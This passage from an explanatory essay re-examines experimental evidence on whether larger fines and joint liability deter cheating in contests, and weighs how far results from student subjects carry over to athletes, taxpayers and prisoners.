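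A much larger fine would have made the comparison clearer. With a fine of 90, nobody should cheat under joint liability, and a manager's vote to cheat would cost 12.5 cents, six times as much as at 65. Wu and Bayer had less room to lower the small fine, because a fine below 40 would no longer deter contestants under individual liability. They could have strengthened the incentives at the small fine by paying more dollars per ECU.

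### How much backfiring the data exclude

In their main tests, which use rounds 11 to 20, Wu and Bayer estimate that joint liability reduced cheating by 10.9 percentage points at the large fine (p = 0.073) and by 0.3 points at the small one (p = 0.964). The second p-value means that the data are compatible with no effect. A confidence interval, unlike the p-value, shows how large an increase in cheating they are also compatible with.

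Wu and Bayer report no confidence intervals for these two differences, but Altman and Bland explain how to calculate them in *How to obtain the confidence interval from a P value* (2011). The p-value determines z, the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero. Dividing the estimate by z gives the standard error, and the 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For the large fine, z is 1.79, so the standard error is 10.9/1.79, or 6.1 points. The table shows the results, with z taken from the normal distribution.

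| Fine | Predicted effect of joint liability | Estimated effect | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | −25 points | −10.9 points | −23 to +1 |
| 55 | +25 points | −0.3 points | −12 to +11 |
| 40 | +25 to +50 points | +2.8 points | −10 to +15 |

For the fine of 40, Wu and Bayer give a p-value of 0.665 but no regression estimate, so the calculation uses the raw difference in the last ten rounds. At the fine of 55, both the estimate and z are so close to zero that rounding could distort the result. Wu's earlier analysis includes a standard error, so it provides a check. Over all 20 rounds, teams cheated 2.4 points more under joint liability, with a standard error of 5.9 points, which gives an interval from −9 to +14. With only about 15 groups per treatment, the true intervals are probably somewhat wider.

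The data therefore rule out the predicted rise of 25 points at either of the smaller fines, but not a rise of 10 points at either fine taken separately. An organiser would care about a 10-point rise, since it is about as large as the reduction that Wu and Bayer count in favour of joint liability at the large fine.

That reduction was less than half the predicted one. If backfiring fell short of its prediction by the same proportion, joint liability would raise cheating by 11 points at the fine of 55, which is at the edge of the interval. With the follow-up, we can narrow the range of likely effects. The average of the estimates for the fines of 40 and 55, weighted by precision, is a rise of about 1 point, with an interval from −7 to +10. A rise much above 10 points is therefore unlikely. A smaller one remains possible, so the results do not fully support Wu and Bayer's conclusion that joint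 liability at worst leaves cheating unchanged.

### The reduction at the large fine

The evidence that joint liability helps at the large fine is also limited. Wu and Bayer found no effect on overall cheating at either fine in the first ten rounds. For the same comparison, the earlier analysis in Wu's thesis gives a p-value of 0.17 over all 20 rounds and 0.08 over the last 12. The later paper's p-value of 0.073 comes from the last ten rounds and a different statistical model.

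Wu and Bayer's strongest result at the large fine is that, in the last ten rounds, neither member wanted to cheat in an estimated 35 per cent of teams under joint liability, significantly more than in any of the other three main treatments. This happened mainly because fewer contestants wanted to cheat when their manager did not. The share of teams in which only the contestant wanted to cheat fell from 23 per cent in the first half to 12 per cent in the second.

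The theory's central claim is that the effect of joint liability depends on the size of the fine. Testing this requires comparing the effects at the two fine levels, which Wu and Bayer do not do. The estimated effects at fines of 65 and 55 differ by 10.6 points. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 8.5 points, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five. The 95% confidence interval runs from 27 points in the predicted direction to 6 points in the opposite direction, which excludes the 50-point difference the theory predicts.

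### What half the contestants cheating means

At fines of 55 and 65, theory predicts that contestants under joint liability cheat half the time on average. Two kinds of equilibrium produce this rate. In one, one contestant in each group always cheats and the other never does. In the other, each cheats with a probability of one half. As in the contest with re-awarding, each contestant wants to do the opposite of the other.

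Wu and Bayer show how often each combination of wishes occurred within teams, but these frequencies cannot distinguish the two equilibria. At the small fine, for example, both equilibria predict that only the manager wants to cheat in half the teams and that both members do in the other half. Effort is hardly more useful. Contestants exert more effort when both teams cheat or both are clean, which happens in half the rounds in the first equilibrium and five-eighths in the second. Predicted average effort is therefore 14.2 in the first and 14.4 in the second, and actual effort varied far too much for that difference to be detectable.

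The round-by-round choices of the two contestants in each group would be much more informative. With fixed roles, one contestant votes to cheat in all 20 rounds and the other in none. If both randomise, about 96 per cent of contestants should vote to cheat in 6 to 14 rounds. Contestants who take turns would also fall in this range, with 10 rounds each, but would never vote to cheat in the same round. Two who randomise should do so in about a quarter of the rounds.

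The published regressions contain a hint that people did not all randomise at the same rate. They estimate lasting differences between teams, which were larger in the second half. By then, a team one standard deviation above average had about 22 times the average team's odds of both members wanting to cheat rather than neither. Fixed roles could explain these differences, but so could differing scruples.

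At the large fine, exactly 50 per cent of contestants' votes were for cheating, as predicted. This does not support either equilibrium, because both require managers to stay clean and managers voted to cheat 56 per cent of the time. A contestant who cares only about money and pays two-thirds of a fine of 65 should cheat only if the rival team cheats less than 25 per cent of the time. Teams in that treatment cheated about 53 per cent of the time, so contestants should have stayed clean. At the fine of 55, the threshold is 75 per cent and teams cheated about 62 per cent of the time, so contestants should have cheated.

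Contestants' cheating fell from 62 to 50 per cent under the larger fine. In Wu's analysis of the last 12 rounds, the difference between the two fines was significant for contestants (p = 0.026) but not for managers, although the theory had predicted that only managers would respond. Wu explains that managers behaved much the same at both fines, so the larger fine gave contestants a reason to cheat less.

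## Student subjects and the limits of a laboratory act of cheating

Many of the participants in these experiments were university students playing for little more than the price of a meal. A sports federation could reasonably object that we can learn little about athletes from these experiments. Students are not offenders, and a few dollars may not tempt or frighten them as a career would. An experimenter cannot collect a fine larger than the money a participant has. Someone who picks a "cheat" option from a menu breaks no real rule, because the instructions allow it. Students also lack the experience that teaches real cheats how to hide what they do and what to expect from rivals.

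How damaging these points are depends on what the experimenter wants to know. A sample of students can give a wrong estimate of how common cheating is but an accurate estimate of how much it changes when the fine rises.

### Level and response

In the contest with a critical fine of 120, people cheat at a fine of F if their dislike of cheating is worth less than 30 − 0.25F. The table shows four hypothetical groups. Within each group, this dislike is spread evenly over the range in the first column.

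| Dislike of cheating | Cheating at a fine of 40 | Cheating at a fine of 80 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 67% | 33% | −33 points |
| 5 to 35 | 50% | 17% | −33 points |
| 0 to 10 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 20 to 30 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

If students are like the first row and athletes like the second, the experiment overstates how much athletes cheat but measures the effect of the fine correctly. If athletes are like the third or fourth row, both estimates are wrong. Doubling the fine has no effect in either row, because in the third everyone still gains from cheating and in the fourth no one was cheating anyway. Students are a good guide to a fine's effect on another group only if that group has a similar number of people who are close to indifferent between cheating and not cheating at that fine.

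### Students and taxpayers

The most useful comparison for fine size comes from a tax experiment. Choo, Fonseca and Myles (2016), in *Do students behave like real taxpayers in the lab?*, recruited 200 students, 200 employees whose employers report their income, and 120 self-employed people who file their own returns. In each of 15 rounds, participants earned money by moving sliders and then declared their earnings. The computer audited them with a probability of 20 or 40 per cent. Anyone caught paid the missing tax plus a fine of 100 or 200 per cent of it. The table shows the average share of income that people declared when they knew the audit probability.

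| Group | 20% audits, smaller fine | 20% audits, larger fine | 40% audits, smaller fine | 40% audits, larger fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 61% | 79% | 64% | 84% |
| Employees | 84% | 81% | 80% | 89% |
| Self-employed | 93% | not tested | 93% | not tested |

For every pound of tax evaded, a taxpayer saves a pound if there is no audit and pays the fine if there is one. A risk-neutral person who cares only about money would therefore break even on evasion with a fine of 400 per cent of the unpaid tax when the audit probability is 20 per cent, and 150 per cent when it is 40 per cent. Doubling the fine makes evasion unprofitable only when the audit probability is 40 per cent.

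In that case, the larger fine reduced the income that students and employees hid by roughly the same proportion. Students hid 16 per cent of their income instead of 36, and employees hid 11 per cent instead of 20, although the employees' change is only marginally significant (p = 0.052). With 20 per cent audits, the larger fine still made students more honest but had no detectable effect on employees. Based on the published standard deviations, this difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.03). An organiser who relied on the student results would overestimate the effect of a larger fine that still leaves cheating profitable.

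The students and employees differed in more than their experience of tax. Students took part in a laboratory, earned £1 for every 30 ECU and received £5 for showing up. Most employees took part online, earned twice as much per ECU and received £20. Choo and colleagues argue that people at home should feel freer to evade, so the setting cannot explain why employees were more honest. But the employees were also 17 years older on average, and the experimenters did not control any of these differences as they did the fine.

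*Experimental Evidence on Taxpayer Compliance* (Fonseca and Myles, 2012), a report for the British tax authority, seems to draw on many of the same sessions, since the two studies' average payments match for both students and employees, so the two are probably not independent evidence. Fonseca and Myles suggest that employees brought a habit of honesty to the experiment, while students treated it as a game. They also note that employees cannot evade tax on their wages in ordinary life. Students may therefore be more like the people a fine has to deter, taxpayers who feel no commitment to paying.

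Employers' reports cannot explain why the self-employed, who have a chance to evade, were the most honest group. Choo and colleagues had expected them to be less honest than employees and more sensitive to audits, partly because of a field experiment in Denmark by Kleven and colleagues. The tax authority there sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters threatening an audit. The letters raised the income reported by people who declared it themselves, and the threat of a guaranteed audit had more effect than the threat of a 50 per cent chance of one. In the laboratory, compliance among the self-employed stayed at 93 per cent when the audit probability doubled. Because they were already so close to full honesty, their results cannot show how real evaders would respond to an audit or a fine.

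Other researchers are more confident that students are suitable subjects. Alm, Bloomquist and McKee studied 449 students and university staff in *Comparing Student and Non-Student Reporting Behavior in Tax Compliance Experiments*. They conclude that the two groups declare different amounts but respond to policy changes in largely the same way. The next table shows how average compliance changed in their data.

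| Change in the rules | Staff | Students |
|---|---|---|
| People become unsure how much tax they owe | −22 points | +7 points |
| The tax agency then tells them | +9 points | +8 points |
| People who file a return can get a tax credit | +23 points | −2 points |
| People who file a return can get unemployment benefit | +27 points | +15 points |

Students' and staff's responses are nearly equal in the second row and have the same sign in the fourth. In the other two rows the signs differ, although the students' rise in the first row is not statistically significant. Alm and colleagues say that the similarity is clearer in regressions that control for differences such as age and income, but the averages alone only partly support their conclusion. Because the penalty was the same throughout, the experiment does not test whether students and staff respond alike to a larger fine.

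In a later article, Alm, Bloomquist and McKee (2015) also compare the laboratory with real tax returns and conclude that people behave similarly in both. This is reassuring about the general pattern of evasion, but two groups that behave alike under one set of penalties can still react differently when the penalties change. Responses can also differ between countries. Choo and colleagues cite an experiment by Gërxhani and Schram in which more frequent audits reduced evasion in the Netherlands but not in Albania.

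### Students and prisoners

Taxpayers are mostly law-abiding, so prisoners are a harder test of the claim that offenders are different. In Khadjavi's stealing game, women prisoners stole less than students did, with or without a fine. The fine reduced the average theft by 44 per cent among students and by 29 per cent among prisoners. The result for prisoners is less certain (p = 0.064 in a two-sided test, against less than 0.001 for students). Khadjavi points out that some prisoners may have doubted the promise of anonymity. If so, they would have stolen little even without a fine, and its effect would look smaller than it was. The experiment compared one fine with none, so it shows that prisoners respond to a fine but not whether a larger one would deter them more.

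Prisoners and students may also differ in which kind of deterrence works better. Block and Gerety (1995), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Differences between Student and Prisoner Reactions*, found that prisoners react more to likely detection and students more to large fines, even though prisoners were no worse than other people at judging their financial interest. For an organiser choosing between more tests and larger fines, this is a more serious problem than a difference in how much the two groups cheat, because results from students would support the wrong policy.

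In a contest, people also have to predict what their rivals will do. Khadjavi and Lange (2013), in *Prisoners and their dilemma*, had women prisoners and students play the prisoner's dilemma. When both players chose at the same time, 56 per cent of prisoners and 37 per cent of students cooperated, according to the magazine Reason. In another version, the second player saw the first player's choice before responding. The Los Angeles Times (2013) reports that 63 per cent of students who moved first cooperated, while the prisoners' rate hardly changed. Second movers in the two groups behaved alike.

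The change in the rules affected students much more than prisoners. Lange told the newspaper that attitudes to risk could explain much of this difference, but that students may also find it easier to guess what other students will do. The second explanation matters for contests with several equilibria, because students who can predict one another may settle on competing honestly at a fine where a more mixed group of rivals would not.

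People do not seem to learn the odds of punishment from experience of crime. Chen, Cingl and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Inmates' Perceptions, Attitudes, and Behavior*, asked 816 male prisoners in the Czech Republic, 1,254 other men and 310 male students to estimate the chances of arrest and imprisonment for crimes such as robbery and car theft. Prisoners gave higher estimates than the others but were no more accurate, even about the type of crime they had committed. Their knowledge did not improve over another year in prison. The prisoners also scored as less impulsive than the other men, mainly because they described themselves as more patient.

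Prisoners, however, are an unrepresentative sample of offenders because they were caught, which may be why they think punishment is likely. Someone who has doped for ten years without a positive test may think it is unlikely, and researchers have no obvious way to recruit such people.

In Khadjavi's game, Choo and colleagues' tax experiment and the simultaneous-move version of the prisoner's dilemma, students were the least honest or least cooperative group. *Testing the Waters*, which compares students with the general population and with workers on Mechanical Turk, similarly finds that students' behaviour in general offers bounds on that of other groups, and that different behaviours are related in much the same way in all the groups. If this also holds for cheating, a fine that deters students should deter most other people too. Relying on this would be risky, because Alm and colleagues'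 students were more honest than the staff in three of the six treatments, and people who enjoy risk may cheat even when students would consider it a bad bet.

### Fines that nobody can pay

The size of a laboratory fine is limited by how much money the participant has. Suppose the players in the contest with a prize of 100 and a detection probability of 25 per cent have no other money. A cheat facing an honest rival wins 80 per cent of the time and, if caught, can lose at most the prize. However large the stated fine, it costs the cheat only 20 on average, while cheating raises expected winnings by 30 before any fine. The fine is then equivalent to disqualification, and raising it further cannot deter anyone who cares only about money.

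If each player has another 50, a cheat who loses the contest and gets caught can pay only 50 of a 120 fine. The fine therefore still costs a cheat only 26.5 on average instead of 30, so cheating is still profitable even though the stated fine equals the critical fine. An experimenter who overlooked this could conclude that people ignore fines.

The usual solution is to give participants money before they can lose it. Khadjavi added 7 units to everyone's account, so a potential thief had 9 units and could always pay the largest fine of 8.75. In Block and Gerety's *Deterring Collusion* (1987), 24 students in Arizona competed in auctions as sellers and could agree to keep prices high. The students first took part in training auctions, and each group of three to five sellers entered the main experiment with 62 to 76 dollars between them. The largest fine was 50 dollars per group, 20 times the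 profit from one successful round of collusion.

These students earned about 65 dollars each on average, a quarter of their monthly income, so laboratory stakes need not be trivial. The training also gave them some practice at collusion before the experimenters measured how they responded to fines. Even so, people may mind losing their savings more than losing money they have just won in an experiment.

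The limit on fines also affects the choice of detection probability. If the organiser detected only 2 per cent of cheats, the critical fine in the contest would be 1,500, or 15 times the prize. Few experimenters could collect that, so they usually make detection much more likely. Fonseca and Myles chose audit probabilities of 20 and 40 per cent because they wanted most participants to experience at least one audit in 15 rounds. At 20 per cent, about 96 per cent of participants would. Someone who cheats in sport or on a tax return may never meet anyone who was caught. A large fine that deters people who see it imposed every few minutes may be less effective when they have only heard about it.

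Higher pay would allow larger fines, but besides making the experiment more realistic, it could change how willing people are to cheat. In the study in Rennes, people lied less when a lie was worth several euros than when it was worth a few cents, so higher stakes can increase both the temptation to lie and the reluctance to do so.

### Permission to cheat

In Wu and Bayer's contests and many others, the experimenter offers cheating as one of the options, so choosing it deceives nobody and breaks no obvious rule. But it still harms an opponent. In the shared-prize example with one contestant on each side, a clean player nets 22.5 ECU against a clean rival but only 10 ECU against a cheat. A participant may refuse to cheat because of that harm, even if the instructions permit it.

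The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the payoffs. Choo and colleagues ran one version of their experiment that didn't mention tax, audits or fines but had the same payoffs as the version with a 20 per cent audit rate and the smaller fine. The table compares the average share of income declared in the two versions.

| Group | Tax wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 61% | 30% |
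| Employees | 84% | 51% |
| Self-employed | 93% | 44% |

Removing the tax wording reduced students' compliance by 31 percentage points, while doubling the fine had raised it by only 18. Choo and colleagues conclude that the groups differ because they bring different norms about tax from outside the laboratory. The results for the self-employed fit this explanation, since their lead over students in compliance shrank from 32 points to 14 without the tax wording. It fits the results for employees less well, because their lead barely changed, from 23 points to 21. Employees' age, pay or method of recruitment may explain more of their lead.

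With neutral wording, people still declared income, even though evading each pound of tax would have gained them 60 pence on average. Caution or confusion could explain some of this, but it suggests that people hold back from evading even without the word "tax".

Choo and colleagues used the neutral wording with only one fine, so their results do not show whether wording changes the effect of a fine. The stealing experiment in Mannheim gives a reason to suspect that it can, because an intermediate sanction significantly increased theft only when the instructions were neutral. Participants may see a fine as a price if nothing else in the instructions suggests that the act is wrong.

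Realistic wording need not make people more honest. Leadbetter's (2020) thesis, *Doping in Sport*, explores whether people behave more dishonestly in a sporting environment than elsewhere, using an experiment that primes participants to think about sport or education. If they do, a neutrally worded contest would understate doping among athletes, whereas neutrally worded tax experiments overstate evasion. The experimenter would then have to decide which words are closest to how athletes think of a banned drug, because an athlete who calls it "preparation" faces a psychologically different choice from a student who reads the word "cheat".

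Letting participants actually lie avoids the problem of permission but creates another. In the experiment by Benistant and colleagues, nobody else saw participants' die rolls, so the experimenters could not have traced a false report to any one person or fined anyone for it. An experiment with fines needs a record of the truth, and participants have to know that somebody can check it. They may then stay honest because they dislike being seen to lie, whatever the fine.

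Laske's experiment combined real lies with fines of different sizes, and fewer people lied when the fine was larger. The evidence that fine size matters therefore does not come only from experiments in which subjects choose cheating from a menu. But Laske's senders faced no rival, so the experiment cannot show whether fines affect false reports in a contest in the same way that they affect pressing a "cheat" button.

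### Who enters the contest

Experimenters usually assign people to a contest, while athletes and job applicants choose to enter one. Contests outside the laboratory may therefore attract people who are more willing to cheat. If so, a random group of students would not represent those contestants, even if students were typical of the general population.

Dutcher and colleagues tested this by having participants do a timed maths task and then report their own scores. In the first part, participants learned only after finishing the task that their pay would depend on these reports. Lying could not have affected how hard they worked, so the false reports gave a clean measure of each person's readiness to lie. In the second part, some participants had to compete in pairs, while others could choose between competing and earning a fixed rate per problem.

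People who had lied more in the first part were no more likely to choose the contest. Their choice depended on how good they thought they were compared with others and how much lying they expected. Some strong performers stayed out because they expected a lot of lying, while some weak ones entered because they expected little and apparently planned to lie more than their rivals. People forced to compete lied even more than those who chose to.

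Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan found the opposite, that dishonest people preferred the contest. Dutcher and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the disagreement. In Faravelli and colleagues' experiment, only 10 of the 20 puzzles had a solution, and participants did not know which. People who had wasted time on an impossible puzzle may have felt entitled to claim to have solved it. Everyone also tried both forms of pay before choosing between them, and lying paid far more in the contest.

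A larger fine can also lower the cheating rate by changing who enters, an effect that an experiment with assigned contestants cannot detect. Suppose 60 honest and 40 dishonest people could enter a contest. If 40 of the honest people stay away because they expect rivals to cheat, 40 of the 60 entrants cheat, or 67 per cent. If the organiser then announces a larger fine and all the honest people enter because they believe it will work, the cheating rate falls to 40 per cent, even if every dishonest person still cheats. The honest entrants would be disappointed and might not return, but an organiser who looked only at the first season would think the fine had deterred cheating.

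### Careers, reputations and late discoveries

A fine is the easiest penalty to reproduce in a laboratory, because it is only money. Fonseca and Myles acknowledge that they could not reproduce the prosecution of a tax evader without greatly complicating the experiment. A career ban is just as difficult to reproduce. An athlete banned for four years may lose a large part of a working life, along with sponsors and training partners, while a participant banned from the next round loses a few minutes of play. Many more of Wu's participants doped in the last period, when a ban could no longer hurt them, but real careers rarely end on a date that everyone knows in advance.

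Experimenters deliberately exclude reputation by promising anonymity, because they want to know what each outcome is worth to a participant and cannot put a monetary value on shame. For self-employed participants, Choo and colleagues used a separate company to handle names and payments, so that the researchers could not link anyone's choices to a name. Anonymity makes the critical fine easier to calculate but removes one of the main things a real cheat stands to lose. In some of Fonseca and Myles's treatments, the computer announced how many audits had taken place and how much money they had raised in fines. This had no significant effect on compliance, but the announcements named nobody, so they could not make anyone ashamed.

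It is hard to predict whether shame would make a larger fine more or less effective. A larger fine changes nothing if the fear of exposure alone is enough to keep an athlete clean. But if that fear is not quite enough, adding even a small fine might deter the athlete, and an anonymous experiment would then overstate the fine needed.

Drug-testing laboratories may learn to detect a drug years after an athlete took it, by which time the prize money is spent. If a person values money a year from now at 10 per cent less than money today, a fine of 1,000 due in eight years feels like a fine of about 430 today. An experimenter could imitate this delay by holding back participants' earnings for months and deducting fines before paying. But participants who doubted they would be paid would fear a deduction less, and the experimenter could not tell whether distrust or impatience had weakened the fine's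 effect.

Real cheats can also lower their chance of being caught, which a laboratory normally fixes. Leadbetter describes the use of drugs that mask other drugs, and recounts the 2016 McLaren Report's finding that Russian officials swapped athletes' urine samples for clean ones, in a scheme that made at least 643 positive tests disappear. Because such people have so much to lose, a larger fine might persuade them to spend more on concealment instead of giving up doping. The fine would then reduce positive tests more than it reduced doping, if it reduced doping at all. An experiment in which participants can only choose whether to cheat would miss this effect.

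Attempts at deterrence can backfire when people have more options. In a field experiment in Minnesota by Slemrod and colleagues, summarised by Choo and colleagues, a letter warned taxpayers that the tax authority would examine their next return closely. People on low and middle incomes reported more income, but people on high incomes reported a good deal less tax than before. One explanation is that they did not expect an audit to find everything. In most laboratory experiments, participants know that an audit will find everything.

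### Must a general theory hold for students?

Experimenters usually answer doubts about student subjects by arguing that Becker's theory is meant to apply to anyone who weighs gains against losses, and that students do this as well as anyone. They reason that if a larger fine fails to deter students who know exactly what they stand to gain and lose, the theory is not general. Choo and colleagues describe a wider disagreement, in which Falk and Heckman hold that real financial incentives make an experiment valid whoever takes part, while Harrison and List stress that participants should have experience of the situation the experiment is meant to represent.

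The reply is a good defence of using students to *reject* a theory if the experiment meets the theory's conditions, but experiments often don't. The joint-liability experiment offered managers about two cents for following the theory's prediction, so their failure to do so is weak evidence of how they would behave if the sum were larger.

This defence of using students is weaker when the theory succeeds. The four groups in the first table of this section all fit the same theory, yet doubling the fine cuts cheating by 33 points in two of them and not at all in the other two. The theory predicts that people have a critical fine but does not specify its size. An experiment with students can confirm that a critical fine exists without showing a federation how large its fines should be.

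The theory also assumes that people know the penalties. Khadjavi discusses a prison survey by Anderson, in which most offenders had been unaware of the likely punishment or had not thought about it. Anderson argued that deterrence requires both information and rational behaviour. Laboratory subjects are told the fine, so an experiment can show that prisoners or students respond to a fine they know about. A federation that doubles its fine can't be sure that athletes know about it, because those most likely to dope may not have read the new rules.

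Block and Gerety offered a bolder version of the reply in their 1987 paper. They argued that if students avoid risk when the sums are modest and the rules are clear, business managers should be at least as cautious in real markets, where much more is at stake. They also thought that managers were probably a little more risk-averse than students. Larger fines should then deter managers at least as well as they deter students.

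The same paper cites a question by Kahneman and Tversky in which 92 per cent of people preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 dollars to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble costs 200 dollars more on average. The choice was hypothetical, but it is similar to the one faced by an athlete who will lose a place on the team without drugs, or a manager who will miss a target without false figures. Participants in an experiment almost always go home with more money than they brought, whether they cheat or not. An experiment that never threatens people with a loss for staying clean may therefore overstate how cautious people are when they cheat to keep what they have, and how well large fines deter them.
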